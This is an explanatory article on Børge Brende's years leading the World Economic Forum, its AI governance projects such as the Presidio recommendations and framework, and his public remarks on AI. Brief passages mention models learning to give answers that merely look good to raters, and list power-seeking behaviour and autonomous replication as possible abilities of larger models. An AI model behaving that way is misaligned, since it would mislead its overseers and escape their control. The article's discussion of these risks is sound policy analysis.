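# Børge Brende and the World Economic Forum on AI governance

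## Børge Brende, the World Economic Forum and its early AI policy work

Børge Brende (born 1965) is a Norwegian politician and diplomat who was president and chief executive of the World Economic Forum from October 2017 to February 2026. The Forum is a Swiss foundation that hosts a meeting of some 3,000 executives, politicians, academics and journalists in Davos each January. It also runs policy projects and publishes reports, and under Brende many of these dealt with artificial intelligence.

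People listened to Brende on AI because he headed the Forum, though he is not a technologist and had no power to make rules in that post. Heads of government and of the large AI companies came to the Forum's meeting, and he often questioned them on stage.

Brende came up through Norway's Conservative Party and sat in parliament from 1997 to 2009. He was environment minister from 2001 to 2004, then trade and industry minister until 2005. He ran the Norwegian Red Cross from 2009 to 2011, worked at the Forum as a managing director, and returned to government as foreign minister from 2013 to 2017. In 2015 he negotiated an interim agreement in which Norway, Canada, Denmark, Russia and the United States ruled out commercial fishing in the international waters of the Arctic. In December 2016, in Beijing, he and the Chinese government restored normal relations between Norway and China, ending a six-year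 freeze that began when the Nobel Committee gave its peace prize to the imprisoned activist Liu Xiaobo. In both cases, governments that disagreed about a great deal settled one limited matter. This experience is relevant to his later emphasis on cooperation over AI, though it would be a stretch to derive his views on AI from it.

### How the Forum works

Klaus Schwab, a German engineer who taught business in Geneva, founded the World Economic Forum in 1971 as the European Management Forum. It took its present name in 1987. Companies provide most of its funding. It has about 1,000 members, typically firms with a turnover above $5 billion, and the fee rises with their level of involvement. In 2011 a basic membership cost $52,000 a year, while a "Strategic Partner", the top tier, paid $527,000. The Forum raised its fees by a fifth in 2014. In fiscal year 2022–2023 it had a record 845 partners,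 120 of them Strategic Partners.

Companies that pay to be partners get contacts and a role in the Forum's work. The World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* calls them "the driving force behind the Forum's programmes", and they take part in its thematic centres, the departments that run its projects. One tier, described in the World Economic Forum's *Strategic Partner Associate*, comes with "privileged access" to networks and experts and a commitment to shape industry, regional and global agendas. So partners pay, among other things, to be involved while others are still deciding what the problem is.

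The Forum calls this way of working "multistakeholder", meaning that companies, governments, academics and civil society groups draft rules or advice together. There is a decent argument for it in technology policy, since officials often know less about a new system than the firm that built it, and a firm is more likely to follow advice it helped to write. But the participants have unequal influence. A multinational can more easily send a policy team to every meeting than a small charity can, and a text that everyone must accept will tend to omit whatever the strongest participant would refuse. Voters chose none of these companies or charities. Critics have for years accused the Forum of helping companies capture public institutions. The worry is stronger than usual with AI because some of the companies taking part sell the systems under discussion. The Forum's trustees include Marc Benioff,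 head of the software company Salesforce, and Julie Sweet, head of the consultancy Accenture.

The Forum has two leaders, a chair and a president, and news reports regularly confuse them. Schwab was the chair and Brende the president. The chair leads the Board of Trustees, who guard the Forum's mission and oversee its work. The president leads the Managing Board, which runs the organisation from day to day and, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance*, reports to the trustees.

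Schwab was also the Forum's founder, and for most of Brende's time he held the title of executive chairman, which suggests that his role went beyond formal oversight. He also provided the ideas that framed the Forum's technology work. His 2016 book, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, popularised that phrase for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies. The programme already had its name and its first office when Brende took over.

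He also did not run that programme himself. The World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance* shows Jeremy Jurgens in charge of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in its list of managers for 2024–2025. Stephan Mergenthaler was chief technology officer and head of artificial intelligence, Cathy Li led a team on AI, data and the metaverse, and Saadia Zahidi ran the centre for economic and social questions. Brende was responsible for all of this work in the way a chief executive is, so any given Forum paper may not reflect his own opinion.

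The Forum's papers are not legally binding. The Forum is a private foundation under Swiss law. Switzerland has given it the status of an "other international body", but that concerns its position in the host country. No group of states has signed a treaty giving it powers over them or over companies. A government can give a Forum text legal force by copying it into a law or a contract, or it can ignore the text without penalty.

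### The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

The Forum announced the Centre in October 2016, with a first office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose products it would discuss. The Forum reasoned that legislation takes years, during which technology keeps changing, so a small team might do better to write a practical tool, test it with one willing government, and give the corrected version to others. Governments and companies lent the Centre staff, called "fellows", to do much of the drafting. In April 2023, the San Francisco office hosted a summit on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) that led to the Forum's AI Governance Alliance.

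Other countries, including Japan, India, Brazil and Rwanda, then opened centres under the same name. Local partners set up these affiliates, usually with government backing, and they matter to the method because they provide places to run trials. The network grew to 19 centres, and on 22 January 2026, during the last Davos meeting of Brende's presidency, the World Economic Forum announced five more.

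(The Forum uses "centre" for its internal departments as well. There are 11 of those in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026*, and they are not the national offices.)

#### Buying AI for the state

The project on public procurement, meaning how governments buy things, shows the method best. It was a shrewd choice for an organisation without legal powers, because a ministry needs no new law to ask how a product works before signing a contract, or to turn down a supplier who cannot explain it. If enough ministries ask, suppliers have a commercial reason to prepare an answer.

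The British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, then in charge of its AI policy, agreed to go first. It wrote a draft with the Centre, and the two published it in September 2019. In June 2020 the Office issued the final text, *Guidelines for AI procurement*, as official guidance. Most of its ten headings can be illustrated with a hypothetical benefits agency that wants software to pick out claims that deserve a second look.

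Under the guidelines, the agency should begin well before it discusses price. It should describe the problem it has, such as too many wrong payments, and let suppliers propose solutions instead of naming a product. It should assemble a team with several kinds of expertise so that the buyer does not have to deal with the supplier alone. It should check whether its records exist in usable form, whether the law allows this use of them, and whether they contain old mistakes. If caseworkers used to investigate one group more than others, software that learns from their files may well do the same. The agency should also set out the expected public benefit alongside the risks.

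At the tender stage, the Office advised officials to avoid "black box" algorithms, whose results nobody can account for, and lock-in, where an agency cannot change supplier without losing its data or starting again. It also advised them to score bids partly on the ethical and technical limits of the system. Finally, the agency has to plan for the years after the purchase. Claims and claimants change, so a model that worked at delivery can start making errors unless someone has the job, and the contractual right, to test it.

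This advice is sensible, and much of it would improve the purchase of any large computer system. Its weakness is that it contains hardly any thresholds. An official has to decide how much explanation is enough for a system to stop being a black box, perhaps under deadline pressure and with a supplier who knows far more. Because the advice is only guidance, an official who departs from it by deciding badly breaks no law.

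The clearest result of the British pilot was the guidance, which the government developed with the Forum and published under its own name. In the same month the Forum released a general version for other countries, *AI Procurement in a Box*, with a workbook and case studies from Britain. Bahrain had signed up for a trial in 2019. In Brazil the affiliate centre tried the material with São Paulo's metro company and the Hospital das Clínicas, a large public hospital in the city. The Forum published lessons from these trials in 2022.

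All of that is evidence of uptake, but it does not show whether any agency bought a better or safer system as a result. That would require comparing purchases made with the guidelines against similar purchases made without them, which the pilots were not designed to do. The pilots could show whether officials found the tool usable, which is worth knowing but is much less than people tend to assume a "pilot" shows.

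#### Faces, toys and boardrooms

Several other projects followed the same pattern, and whether a public authority was involved from the start seems to have mattered a lot.

Singapore's government had published a voluntary framework for companies that use AI. In January 2020 it added a self-assessment guide, developed with the Centre, which turned the framework's principles into questions companies could ask themselves. As in Britain, the government published the guide as its own, which gave it an obvious audience and someone responsible for maintaining it.

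The Centre began its work on facial recognition in 2020 with a fairly mild use, moving passengers through airports and stations, and worked with French companies and the French standards body AFNOR. Companies would answer a questionnaire about their systems and an outside auditor could check the answers, which made the design easier to enforce than a list of principles. In 2021 the Forum turned to a harder case, police investigations, together with Interpol, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice (UNICRI) and the Dutch police. Under their framework, police should use the technology only where it is necessary and proportionate, and a trained person should review the software's proposed matches. Police forces in several countries, including the Netherlands, Sweden and New Zealand, tested the framework, and the partners issued a revised version in November 2022.

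That is probably the most substantial testing any of these tools received. It also shows how much the choice of partners affects the result. With police forces at its core, the project was always likely to focus on how police should use facial recognition, while many civil liberties groups at the time were asking whether police should use it at all.

The work on children had no comparable authority behind it. In March 2022 the Forum published *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a toolkit for companies and parents. Its most concrete proposal was a label for toys and other products, similar to a nutrition label on food, showing whether a product has a camera or microphone, what age it suits and what happens to the data it collects. The idea is attractive, but a label helps parents compare toys only if most manufacturers print it, and the makers of the worst toys have the least reason to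 do so voluntarily. The Forum cannot require them to print it, as a regulator could.

The Forum published *Empowering AI Leadership* for company boards in January 2020. It is a set of modules on subjects such as ethics, risk, audit and cybersecurity, with questions that directors can put to their managers. A version for senior executives followed two years later. The Forum was familiar with the intended readers, since they were the kind of people who pay its fees. The effect is very hard to trace because boards do not publish the questions they ask.

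By 2026 AI, previously one of several subjects at the Centre, had a separate centre of its own. The leadership pages of the *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) list Cathy Li as head of the Centre for AI Excellence.

### Brende's departure and the succession

In February 2026 the Forum opened a review of Brende's contacts with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after files indicated that the two had dined together several times and exchanged messages. Brende told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that he had met Epstein only in business settings and had not known of his criminal background (Fortune, 2026). He resigned on 26 February. The co-chairs stated in the World Economic Forum's *News Release* (2026) that outside counsel had finished the review and found "no additional concerns beyond what has been previously disclosed". Managing director for institutional operations Alois Zwinggi became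 interim president and chief executive.

Schwab stepped down as chair in April 2025, and the World Economic Forum (2025) named Peter Brabeck-Letmathe as interim chair. Brabeck-Letmathe resigned that August, and the trustees then elected two co-chairs, Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug maker Roche.

On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank and a trustee for years. She is to start in the second half of March 2027, and Fink and Hoffmann will stay on until then, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). Lagarde said she plans to accept once the bank's ethics committee has assessed the move, as reported in Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026).

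Some outlets called Lagarde the new "president", including The Brussels Times in *Christine Lagarde elected president of World Economic Forum* (2026), but the post is the one Schwab held. The trustees promised in February to look for a permanent successor to Brende, and they appear not to have announced one by the time of the vote on Lagarde. The annual report of September 2026 still lists Zwinggi in Brende's old job, with the title "President and CEO", without the word "interim".

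## What Brende has said about AI

In opening speeches, interviews and conference panels, Brende has usually spoken about AI for only a few sentences while discussing trade, debt or war. Some ideas recur between January 2024 and January 2026, and he gave reasons for them, but his remarks don't set out a plan for regulating AI.

### At Davos, 2024 to 2026

The theme of the Forum's annual meeting on 15–19 January 2024 was "Rebuilding Trust". Brende told Economy Middle East (2024) beforehand that falling trust between countries made it harder for them to act on shared problems. The benefits of AI "can be enormous", he said, "but there are also grave risks". (The magazine prints this passage without a speaker's name, but he was its only interviewee.) He cited United Nations secretary-general António Guterres's warning to the Security Council that badly governed AI could do damage "on an unimaginable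 scale". To address these risks, he pointed to the AI Governance Alliance, the Forum's new membership body on AI, as a place to write guidelines for ethical use.

Brende's reported remarks during the week were about topics other than AI. According to *Davos 2024* (Markovitz, 2024), the Forum's round-up of the week, he opened with the geopolitical situation. In the closing statement carried by Rediff's *WEF* (2024), he spoke about rising temperatures, a fragile economy and security.

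AI nevertheless had a large place in the programme. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) lists "Artificial Intelligence as a Driving Force for the Economy and Society" as one of four themes. GZERO Media's *Are leaders asking the right questions about AI?* (2024) counts nearly two dozen panels with "AI" in their titles. The main street also had an "AI House". The sessions dealt largely with how generative AI would affect work, how governments should regulate it and who would share in the gains. The Forum also released the alliance's first papers that week.

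A year later the theme was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age". In his opening address, Klaus Schwab, then the Forum's chair, described the Intelligent Age as a period in which AI and other technologies transform economies, businesses and personal lives. Brende spoke just before him. In the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Welcoming Remarks and Special Address* (2025), he compares the moment with 1918, 1945 and 1989, partly because of "rapid advancements in technologies that are reshaping the economies". He did not mention AI by name, despite the theme.

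The 2025 meeting had around 500 sessions and workshops, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025), a digest of the debates, counted 75 sessions on AI and digital subjects. "The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?" had the most mentions of AI, and its speakers disagreed about whether people might lose control of such systems. In most other sessions, discussion had shifted from extinction to more immediate concerns, such as job losses, misinformation and cybercrime, and to the practical use of AI in companies. Digital Watch also complained that the discussions had left out the risk of an AI investment bubble, which Brende himself raised ten months later.

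The 2026 meeting, on the theme "A Spirit of Dialogue", was his last, and by then technology was central to how he explained the world economy. In a 17 January interview reported in NewKerala's *WEF Chief Warns of Debt, Geopolitics as Key Threats to Global Growth* (2026), he called the economy very resilient, "mainly thanks to the huge investments in artificial intelligence and related technologies".

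The same idea was central to his opening remarks on 20 January. He recalled that a year earlier, people at Davos had feared a decade of slow growth like the 1970s. Now the International Monetary Fund expected growth of 3.3%, and he was less worried about the longer run because investors had put $1.5 trillion into "the new technologies" in the past year. "If we get it right", he said, these could be "the new driver of growth for decades to come", and the growth would help governments deal with debts that were the highest since 1945. Digital Watch's *Welcoming Remarks and Special Address* (2026) includes a transcript and a summary, but the summary leaves out the "if", which makes him sound surer than he was. He again said "new technologies" rather than AI, though the interview three days earlier suggests he mainly meant AI.

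AI dominated the discussions that followed, according to Landay and Parli's *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for AI. They found that leaders were more interested in financial returns than in hype, and were also interested in changes at work and "sovereign AI", a country's ability to run AI systems that it controls. One session on the day of Brende's speech, *AI Power Play, No Referees* (Digital Watch, 2026), was about how AI shifts power between countries.

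### Growth and bubbles

In Doha in December 2024, Brende said that generative AI could raise productivity, the amount people produce per hour worked, by 10% in the coming decade. He repeated the figure in Berlin in an interview with the German news agency dpa, which appears in Daily Sabah's *New WEF head warns of potential AI, crypto bubbles* (2025). He explained his reasoning to reporters in São Paulo on 5 November 2025, according to Griffin's Reuters report *World Economic Forum chief warns of three possible 'bubbles' in global economy* (2025). Brende argued that new technologies have raised productivity over time, and that only higher productivity makes a society more prosperous in the long run, because employers can then pay better salaries.

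A gain of 10% over ten years is slightly under 1% a year, which is roughly how fast productivity in many rich countries has grown lately. Brende presumably meant 10% on top of that growth, which would about double the rate, because he called the technologies "a big paradigm shift" and a gain of 10% in total would change almost nothing. The reports of his remarks cite no study for the figure.

Economists usually measure government debt against the size of the economy, so growth can lower the ratio. A country that owes as much as it produces in a year has a ratio of 100%. If its economy grows by an extra 10% and it borrows nothing more, the ratio falls to about 91%. That would be a welcome but modest improvement over a decade, and a government that spends the extra tax revenue will not achieve even that.

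Brende's claim that AI investment was already holding up the economy is separate because it concerns current spending. Building a data centre raises output during construction, even if the computers are never used well. Some of that output is counted in other countries, because national output includes only what a country produces at home. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Texas therefore adds little to the American total. In his Davos speech, Brende gave the $1.5 trillion and the 3.3% growth forecast but didn't say how much of the growth came from the spending, so it is hard to judge whether "mainly", the word he used in an interview three days earlier, was accurate.

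Even if Brende was right about the present, his forecast for the decade could still be wrong. Productivity will see a lasting rise only if firms produce more per hour with the finished systems, and heavy spending on data centres can come years before that happens, or never lead to it.

In the Berlin interview, Brende said that $500 billion had been invested in AI alone that year and that a bubble might be developing in AI or in cryptocurrency. Michael West Media's *World Economic Forum head warns of AI, crypto bubbles* (2025) dates the interview to 3 November at the latest. Two days later in São Paulo, while technology shares were falling sharply around the world, Brende added government debt as a third possible bubble.

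Brende warned of an AI bubble in November and praised AI investment in January, and both positions can be right. A bubble forms when buyers pay far more for an asset than it will ever earn them. Many investors in British railways lost their money in the 1840s, but the country still had the railways. Brende seems to have had something like this in mind, since he told dpa that investors would have to be patient and that the new technologies would drive growth.

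Brende cited the size of the investment as a reason to worry in Berlin ($500 billion) and as a reason to worry less at Davos ($1.5 trillion). (Spending did not necessarily triple, because the first figure covered AI and the second covered "new technologies" in general.) We cannot judge from the amount alone whether the money was invested wisely. We would also need to know what the companies earn from the data centres, and he gave no figures on that. His second and third bubbles are also connected. If governments borrow because they expect AI-driven growth and the growth does not come, their debt becomes harder to service just when falling share prices reduce tax revenue.

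### Office jobs

Brende's starkest remark about AI was about white-collar work. He said in São Paulo that, in the worst case, there could be a "Rust Belt" in "those big cities that have a lot of back offices". The original Rust Belt is the part of the American Midwest and Northeast where factories closed in the late twentieth century and towns declined with them. He mentioned recent job cuts at Amazon and Nestlé as evidence that something similar might be starting.

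The comparison is useful because it concerns places as well as occupations. When one large employer in a city lays off thousands of clerks, they all look for similar jobs at the same time, local shops lose customers, and the city has less tax revenue to help them. The same number of layoffs spread across a country would do less damage. But announcements by two companies are weak evidence, since firms cut staff for many reasons and may like to attribute the cuts to technology.

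Six months later, a commentary in Fortune (2026) gave projections for much the same idea, which it called the "Wired Belt". The American knowledge-economy cities in this belt, from Raleigh-Durham to Boston, would lose 3.6 times as many jobs and 5.2 times as much income as Rust Belt cities. The San Jose area in California ranks first, with 9.9% of its jobs at risk.

These figures are consistent with Brende's view that the harm could be concentrated in prosperous cities, but they point to different workers. He was thinking of back-office staff who process invoices and claims. The commentary forecasts that AI will displace 55.2% of computer programmers and 30.8% of management analysts, and it says that call centre agents are not its focus. If that is right, technology and research centres are more exposed than the cities where companies put their routine paperwork. These numbers are all forecasts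 of jobs at risk, so they cannot confirm that Brende's worst case has begun.

Brende's argument about wages also does not fully answer this warning. Higher productivity means that an employer can pay better salaries, as he put it, but does not ensure that the employer will. A company whose software does half the work has more money for the remaining staff and less need to compete for them. Brende told dpa that "we will also need to make sure" the benefits "trickle down", without saying who should do this or how. Larry Fink, the Forum's co-chair, spoke directly after him at Davos in 2026 and expressed the same worry more forcefully. If AI did to white-collar workers what globalisation had done to blue-collar ones, Fink said, leaders needed "a credible plan for broad participation in these gains".

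### Trust, and rules for two rivals

Brende talked about trust between governments, and whether they could work together without much of it. The 2024 interview ends by calling trust in technology fundamental, but that sentence is the magazine's. Brende also presided over a meeting called "Rebuilding Trust" where AI was a major topic, but this doesn't show that he thinks people will adopt AI only once they trust it.

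Brende said that countries that compete could still cooperate, as fierce rivals in business do. His example was the soft drink makers Coca-Cola, Pepsi and Dr Pepper, which cooperated on plastic waste while competing for customers.

He applied the idea to AI on 8 December 2024 at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar, in a session on the geopolitics of the technology. The fullest account is *WEF president calls for an algorithm to control other algorithms* (2024) in The Sociable, a technology site critical of the Forum. Brende said that the United States and China both understood that whoever came out ahead in AI would be the most powerful nation, but he hoped they would see that it was in their own interest "to agree on some traffic rules". He said they should agree on cybercrime, for example, because it costs them both money.

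(The Sociable also quotes him as putting those losses at $10 trillion a year and saying that only 20% of Africans have internet access. The Qatar News Agency's report in The Peninsula's *Experts at Doha Forum call for turning AI into tool* (2024) credits the two figures to other members of the panel. Both accounts have him saying that countries without reliable electricity and internet will struggle to take part in the AI boom.)

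The comparison to "traffic rules" may fit some AI agreements better than others. Even drivers in a hurry want everyone to keep to the same side of the road, and a driver who breaks that rule alone is likely to crash. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and such agreements largely enforce themselves. Shared technical standards for AI might work this way. A limit on how powerful a model either country may build would be much harder to keep, because each side would gain by secretly breaking it while the other obeyed. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and it needs inspection or some penalty for cheating.

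The soft drink example has the same limitation. An agreement about plastic waste does not decide whether Coke or Pepsi sells more, but a rule that slows AI development might well decide which country leads. Brende told dpa in 2025 that the two powers were in "a competition for hegemony or dominance in technology" and that the winner would be the most powerful nation to come out of the century. If leaders believe that, they have a strong reason to refuse any rule that could make them fall behind. His argument for cooperation is therefore most convincing on matters such as cybercrime, where an agreement would not affect the race, and weakest on limits to the most powerful systems.

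### Human control

Brende also came closest in Doha to discussing whether people can keep control of AI. He thought it was "a good idea that the humans are on top of the algorithms" and proposed "an agreement on the algorithm above the algorithms", perhaps one that could "control that the algorithms do work in the interest of humankind".

The headline in The Sociable presented this as a call for one algorithm to control the others. Brende may have meant something milder. The Norwegian verb *kontrollere*, followed by "that", usually means to check, and "control that the algorithms do work" reads like a translation from Norwegian. If so, he wanted a system that would inspect other systems and report when they went wrong. AI companies already use some models to monitor others, but Brende's version would require rival governments to agree on what counts as the interest of humankind and who builds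 the inspecting system and makes sure it is reliable. The reports of the session don't record an answer to these questions.

Six weeks later, on 22 January 2025 (United Nations, 2025), Guterres told the Davos meeting that the climate crisis and the "ungoverned expansion" of AI were two new existential threats. Brende then questioned him on stage, which gave him a good opportunity to return to the subject. The transcript of Guterres's address, *Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum*, shows that they discussed Gaza, Syria, Iran, wars in Africa and the Security Council. Brende came closest to mentioning AI when he included "making sure that technology works in the interest of humankind" in a list of problems that cross borders. The ceasefire in Gaza was only days old, so his choice of questions is poor evidence of how seriously he took the warning.

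In the Berlin interview, Brende listed "superintelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people, with quantum computing, autonomous vehicles and synthetic biology as technologies in which countries compete to lead. In these speeches and interviews, he did not discuss human extinction or the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, known as alignment. His views on both are unknown.

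Since leaving the Forum, Brende has become chief executive of Kvigtinden Advisory and advises companies and institutions on geopolitics and trade, according to his Doha Forum speaker page, *Børge Brende*. The latest remarks on AI traceable to him date from January 2026.

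## The AI Governance Alliance and the Presidio documents

The AI Governance Alliance was seven months old when Brende pointed to it in January 2024 as a place to write guidelines. It grew out of a meeting on 26–28 April 2023 at the Presidio, a former army post in San Francisco where the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution had its office. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six weeks earlier, and few governments had rules ready for such systems. More than 100 people attended, mostly from companies and universities, along with some officials, investors and members of civil society groups.

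The Centre ran the meeting with AI Commons, a non-profit organisation. Klaus Schwab spoke for the Forum. He called for action "before the window of opportunity for guiding the technology closes" in the World Economic Forum's press release on the summit, *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023). The World Economic Forum's *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023), published in June, sets out the participants' proposals in 30 short paragraphs.

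On 15 June 2023 the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance to build on the Presidio recommendations. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), the alliance had three areas of work: safe systems, responsible use by organisations, and regulation. The announcement includes statements from Jeremy Jurgens, a managing director of the Forum, and from executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, but none from a government, a university or a charity.

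Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, led the alliance, and her biography, the World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li*, describes her as "spearheading" it. Jurgens spoke for the Forum again at a second San Francisco summit that November, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). The announcements of both summits, the launch and the alliance's first papers do not mention Brende, and nothing in these documents suggests that he shaped what the alliance wrote.

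### The thirty recommendations

Sixteen of the recommendations are about developing and releasing generative AI responsibly, five are about open innovation and international collaboration, and nine are about social progress, which includes schooling, help for displaced workers and access for poorer countries. Most are a few sentences long and set no deadline, though a handful have more substance.

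Recommendations 3 and 4 deal with aligning models with human values and preferences. Developers should take part in discussions about values while they design a model, and the feedback they train it on should represent the people who will use it. Representative feedback matters because a model trained on people's ratings learns its raters' tastes. A broader group of raters helps with that, but it does not help much when a model has learned to give answers that look good to raters even though better answers exist. Many alignment researchers worry more about this second problem.

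Recommendation 6 is about red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The participants wanted people from different backgrounds on these teams, because testers who all speak English will miss problems that occur in Hausa. They did not propose a response for a company whose red team finds a serious problem the week before a launch.

Under recommendation 9, auditors should be able to trace a model's history, from the origin of its data through training to its behaviour in use. A record of the training data might help an auditor work out why a model keeps making the same mistake. Recommendation 10 covers tracing content, so that people can tell whether a machine made a picture or a text. For example, a label warns someone looking at a fake photograph.

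Recommendation 13 is the boldest proposal. Under it, policy-makers and businesses would review AI models step by step, before and after release, as in clinical trials or car manufacturing. An independent auditor or an international agency would oversee the reviews, possibly with certificates or licences.

A drug company has to prove its case for a medicine in clinical trials, first on a small group and then on larger ones, and it cannot sell the medicine until a regulator accepts the results. A similar rule for AI would be a big change, because developers in most countries could release a model whenever they judged it ready. But a clinical trial tests a medicine against a particular condition, while a general model has uses its makers never thought of. Someone would have to decide which uses to test and what counts as a pass. The participants left this open, along with the more important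 question of whether a company could release a model that failed.

Recommendation 13 also fits poorly with recommendations 18 and 19, which favour sharing source code and models. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can recall it the way a regulator can order a drug off the shelves. The participants asked for "responsible" sharing but did not settle what that would rule out.

Recommendation 21 is that policy-makers consider a global initiative on AI governance. The initiative would bring experts together, widen access to infrastructure and help countries respond to AI risks in compatible ways. As described, it would have no power to inspect, so it could not do the job of the agency in recommendation 13.

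None of the 30 recommendations mentions human extinction or the loss of human control over AI, though both were in the news that spring. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in the field, sat on the summit's steering committee. Bengio had signed an open letter in March asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models, and in May he signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed such fears. The Forum gave no reason for the omission, but it described the recommendations as the product of consensus. The reason may be that Bengio and LeCun were unlikely to both accept a text that took a position on extinction.

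(Six of the committee's eight members worked for Meta, Google or Sony. The long list of contributors includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.)

### The Presidio AI Framework

The alliance released its first three papers at Davos on 18 January 2024, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). The most technical was the Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024). Seven IBM employees worked on it as project fellows. The working group that commented on drafts included people from Microsoft, Google, Huawei and Tencent, several academics, and a strategist from the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the March 2023 letter.

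The Presidio AI Framework covers foundation models, large general models that others adapt to particular uses. Often one company trains the model and another deploys it, so each can assume that the other has dealt with the risks. The framework is meant to prevent this by setting out who does what and when.

They distinguished four actors:

- A **model creator** designs, trains and releases the model.
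- A **model adapter** fits it to a particular task.
- A **model user** works with it directly, through an interface that the creator provides.
- An **application user** meets it only inside another product.

Creators and adapters may also have validators, who are employees that test the model, and auditors, who are outsiders that certify it.

The "expanded life cycle" follows a model from its creator to the people who use or adapt it. The creator gathers data, which may be public, private or under copyright, and then designs, trains, tests and approves the model. After release, some people use the model as it is. Adapters choose a model for their task, adjust it, test it again and build it into an application.

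A lot depends on how the creator releases the model. The drafters described five levels of release, drawing on work by Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face.

| Level of release | What outsiders get | Main safety benefit | Main safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No direct access | The creator controls all use, and responsibility is clear | Outsiders can hardly audit the model |
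| Hosted | An interface that the creator runs | The creator can block answers to sensitive requests and track use | Outsiders learn little about how the model works |
| API | A connection for their own software | Adapters and researchers can work with the model while the creator keeps control | Attackers may infer details of the model |
| Downloadable | Parts of the model to run themselves | Adapters can inspect and change the model | The creator struggles to monitor use, and people can bypass safeguards |
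| Fully open | Everything, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Anyone can audit or improve the model | Misuse is most likely, and accountability is unclear |

The drafters thought that misuse, including deepfakes and the design of harmful biological compounds, could become more likely as models were released more openly, unless oversight kept up. They did not set a capability threshold above which a creator should keep a model closed. Agreement on a threshold would have been hard to reach, since Meta's Nick Clegg had argued at the alliance's launch for developing powerful technologies openly.

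The framework matches each phase with a few common guardrails, which are tools and procedures meant to prevent harm. While building the model, the creator should use red teams and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the main model to score well on those predictions. At release, the creator should document the model and restrict its use through licences and filters. The adapter may then watermark the output and should watch for drift, which happens when a model's output moves away from what people expect as data and conditions change.

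The drafters described the limits of each tool. Red teams can miss risks nobody knows about yet, human feedback can introduce new biases, and paraphrasing a text may defeat its watermark.

"Shift left" is a term from software engineering for testing early, because early stages are on the left of a project chart. Here it means that creators add guardrails while building a model instead of waiting for release, and add more at release instead of leaving them to whoever uses the model. Adapters likewise add theirs before their application goes live. Acting early can save money. For example, in some countries a person can demand that a company delete their personal data from a model, and the creator may have to retrain the model to comply, which costs much more than leaving the data out of the training set.

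The argument is convincing for faults that would affect everyone, since one creator can fix what thousands of adapters would otherwise have to fix separately. It is weaker for risks that depend on how a model is used, which its creator often can't foresee. Incentives are also a problem, because the creator pays for early work while the adapters get much of the benefit, and a voluntary framework doesn't change that.

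### An invented example

To see how the framework divides the work, suppose a bank downloads a model and adapts it to answer customers' questions about mortgages.

The company that trained the model is the creator. It should have tested the model with red teams, kept personal data out of training as far as it could, and published the model's known weaknesses along with a licence stating permitted uses. Once the bank has its copy, the creator can see little of what happens to it.

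As the adapter, the bank has to ask what could go wrong in this particular use. A wrong answer about an early repayment fee, for example, might cost a family thousands. The bank could train the model further (fine-tuning) on old letters to customers, or leave it unchanged and have it look up the current terms before each answer, which is easier to keep up to date. Either way, the bank's validators should test the result, and the bank may also want an outside auditor. After the launch, the bank has to catch errors such as the system quoting February's mortgage rates after they change in March.

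The customers are application users. They mostly depend on the work of the other two.

Suppose the system wrongly tells a customer that she can repay early without a fee. If the bank skipped its tests, the fault is clearly the bank's, and if the creator hid a known defect, much of the fault is the creator's. But the defect may have come from the original training and shown up only after the bank's fine-tuning. The framework treats such cases as "shared responsibility" but has no rule for dividing it. It would help the two companies write a contract, but a court could not determine from it who should pay.

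The drafters promised a longer list of guardrails and a checklist for putting the framework into practice. The alliance's timeline, which runs to June 2026, does not list a Presidio checklist as a separate publication.

### Later papers

The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (October 2024) addresses responsibility and gives governments advice under three headings. The alliance's working group on regulation, which had more than 110 members, wrote it with Accenture.

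"Harness past" means checking existing law before writing more. For example, anti-money-laundering rules require a bank to collect extensive information about its clients, while data protection law requires it to collect as little as possible, and a bank that uses generative AI has to satisfy both. On responsibility, the group advised governments to consider how much control and influence each company had over a model and what resources it had to fix problems. These criteria are a better starting point for the mortgage case than "shared responsibility", but they are far from enough to decide it.

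"Build present" covers drawing on companies, universities and civil society groups through tax incentives, public purchasing and access to data. "Plan future" covers preparing for what AI may do next, and in it the alliance came closer to the subject missing in 2023. The alliance listed "power-seeking behaviours" and autonomous replication among the abilities that might emerge in larger models, and called for treaties or other norms to prohibit certain kinds of AI research and use. It also warned against putting long-term risks ahead of harms already happening. Its members included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the May 2023 statement on extinction.

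Since then the alliance has turned to AI agents, systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context, so that companies can match safeguards to each agent. In a December summary, the World Economic Forum (2025) advised organisations to bring in an agent as rigorously as they would a new employee.

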